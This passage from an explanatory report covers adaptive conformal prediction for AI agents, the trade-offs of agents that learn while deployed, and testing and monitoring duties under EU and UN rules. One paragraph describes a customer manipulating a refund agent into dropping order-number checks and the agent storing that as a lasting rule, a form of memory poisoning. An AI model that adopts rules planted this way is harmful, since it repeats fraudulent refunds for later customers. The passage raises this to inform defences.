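where err*ₜ* is 1 if the true value fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. The step size γ, which is unrelated to the discount factor in reinforcement learning, controls how quickly the range changes. With γ = 0.005, the value the researchers used, each miss lowers α*ₜ* by 0.0045 and each hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, which keeps the long-run miss rate close to 10%.

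After *T* predictions, the actual miss rate differs from the target by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (*T*γ).

If α₁ is also 10%, the difference is at most 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and less than one point after 20,000. This holds for any sequence of data, even one chosen by an opponent, because α*ₜ* can't drift far. Once it falls below zero, the predicted range includes every possible value, so it must contain the next value, and α*ₜ* rises again.

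Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock market volatility for 12 stocks. They show results for four, chosen because ranges with a fixed α had clearly failed on them. For Fannie Mae, for example, the fixed method failed during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage, measured over two-year windows, stayed within the variation that chance would produce. It also performed well on the other eight stocks.

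The guarantee covers only the long-run average. If a strike suddenly makes every delivery late, the agent in the example could miss 23 times in a row before α*ₜ* fell below zero. With γ = 0.05, it could miss only three times, but the range would swing more widely under normal conditions. The 2021 paper also has a result for shorter periods, but it needs assumptions that *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) treats as unrealistic, such as knowing the size of the shift. The later paper's method doesn't need those assumptions and adapts to shifts of varying size, but it still can't guarantee that any particular prediction is right.

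The method also needs the true value after each prediction, so it can't correct errors that nobody discovers. An accurate range doesn't make the agent's next action safe. The agent may correctly predict that a parcel will arrive within six days and still refund the wrong order. A developer can use the range as a warning, for instance by sending a case to a person when the range becomes too wide.

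### Should an agent learn while it works?

Adaptive conformal inference changes a single number. An agent that learns during use can change much more, by keeping notes from earlier sessions or updating its neural network. It can adapt before its developers notice that conditions have changed, but customers are then using an agent that differs from the one that passed the tests. Freezing the agent prevents this, but the tests gradually become outdated as conditions change.

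Suppose the shop receives 1,000 requests a day, and a change raises the agent's failure rate from 1% to 10%. A frozen agent fails at the higher rate for the 21 days the shop takes to release a repaired version, causing 1,890 extra failures. An agent that learns the new rules in three days causes 270, so learning prevents 1,620. But the agent might learn something harmful. If this makes it fail on half of all requests for ten days, it causes 4,900 extra failures. With these numbers, learning is better unless the chance of such a mistake is above 33%.

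Learning is harder to justify if the agent could learn a more serious mistake, such as sending money to thieves. If each of those failures does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, learning is worthwhile only if the chance of a harmful mistake is below 0.33%. Developers would need to see about 900 changes without such a mistake to support a figure that low.

In a 2026 Apple test that simulated 30 days, Claude Haiku 4.5 did much better with an external memory system than without memory. But Shanghai AI Lab found that some experiences stored in memory can make self-improving agents less safe. Neither result shows how often a business agent would learn something harmful. Huo and colleagues list the reliability of self-modifying agents as an open problem.

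Learning also gives attackers a way to cause lasting damage. A customer might convince the refund agent that it no longer needs order numbers. If the agent is frozen and has no memory, it makes one bad decision, but if it records the claim as a rule, it may repeat the mistake with every later customer.

Developers can combine the two approaches by letting the agent propose changes and having a separate program test them before use. They can save copies of the agent's memory in case they need to restore an earlier version, and clear temporary information after each session. They can also limit what the agent can learn to change. For example, it might learn how to use a new payment tool while separate software still enforces the maximum refund. A robot that infers a floor's friction through a network with fixed weights is easier to test than an agent that rewrites its own rules, because developers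 can test the inference along with the rest of the policy.

### Which testing and monitoring duties are binding?

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The high-risk category covers specified uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, so an agent that ranks job applicants would probably qualify, while one that handles refunds probably would not. For systems that keep learning during use, providers must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later decisions. Tests in real-world conditions before release will require registration and, in general, the participants' consent.

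The EU has postponed most of the duties for high-risk AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the date for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. AI in products that already have EU safety rules now has until August 2, 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* describes the monitoring requirement as in force with a grace period. Companies therefore know what to prepare for, but most don't have to comply yet.

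On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted two sets of rules for driverless vehicles, which Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and a corresponding UN Regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the technical regulation requires manufacturers to have a safety management system and to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. Manufacturers must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, and monitor vehicles after release. The draft did not set a single performance threshold, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

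CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a UN official expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027. Even then, they will not bind every manufacturer, because a UN Regulation applies only in countries that adopt it and a global technical regulation takes effect through each country's own laws. Bennett Jones expects Canada to update its vehicle standards in the coming years. Waymo's duties in the United States still come from American rules, such as California's permits and the federal requirement to report safety defects.

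Guidance for software agents, which is mostly voluntary, increasingly recommends validated deployment: setting criteria in advance for releasing, updating and withdrawing an agent, and making them stricter as the agent gains autonomy or takes on more sensitive work. Singapore's framework for agentic AI calls for checks after release that the agent still works as expected and has not drifted. Amazon's cloud division recommends reducing an agent's autonomy automatically after a security incident. A customer can make these practices binding by contract, but the guidance alone doesn't oblige a company to retest its agent when conditions change.
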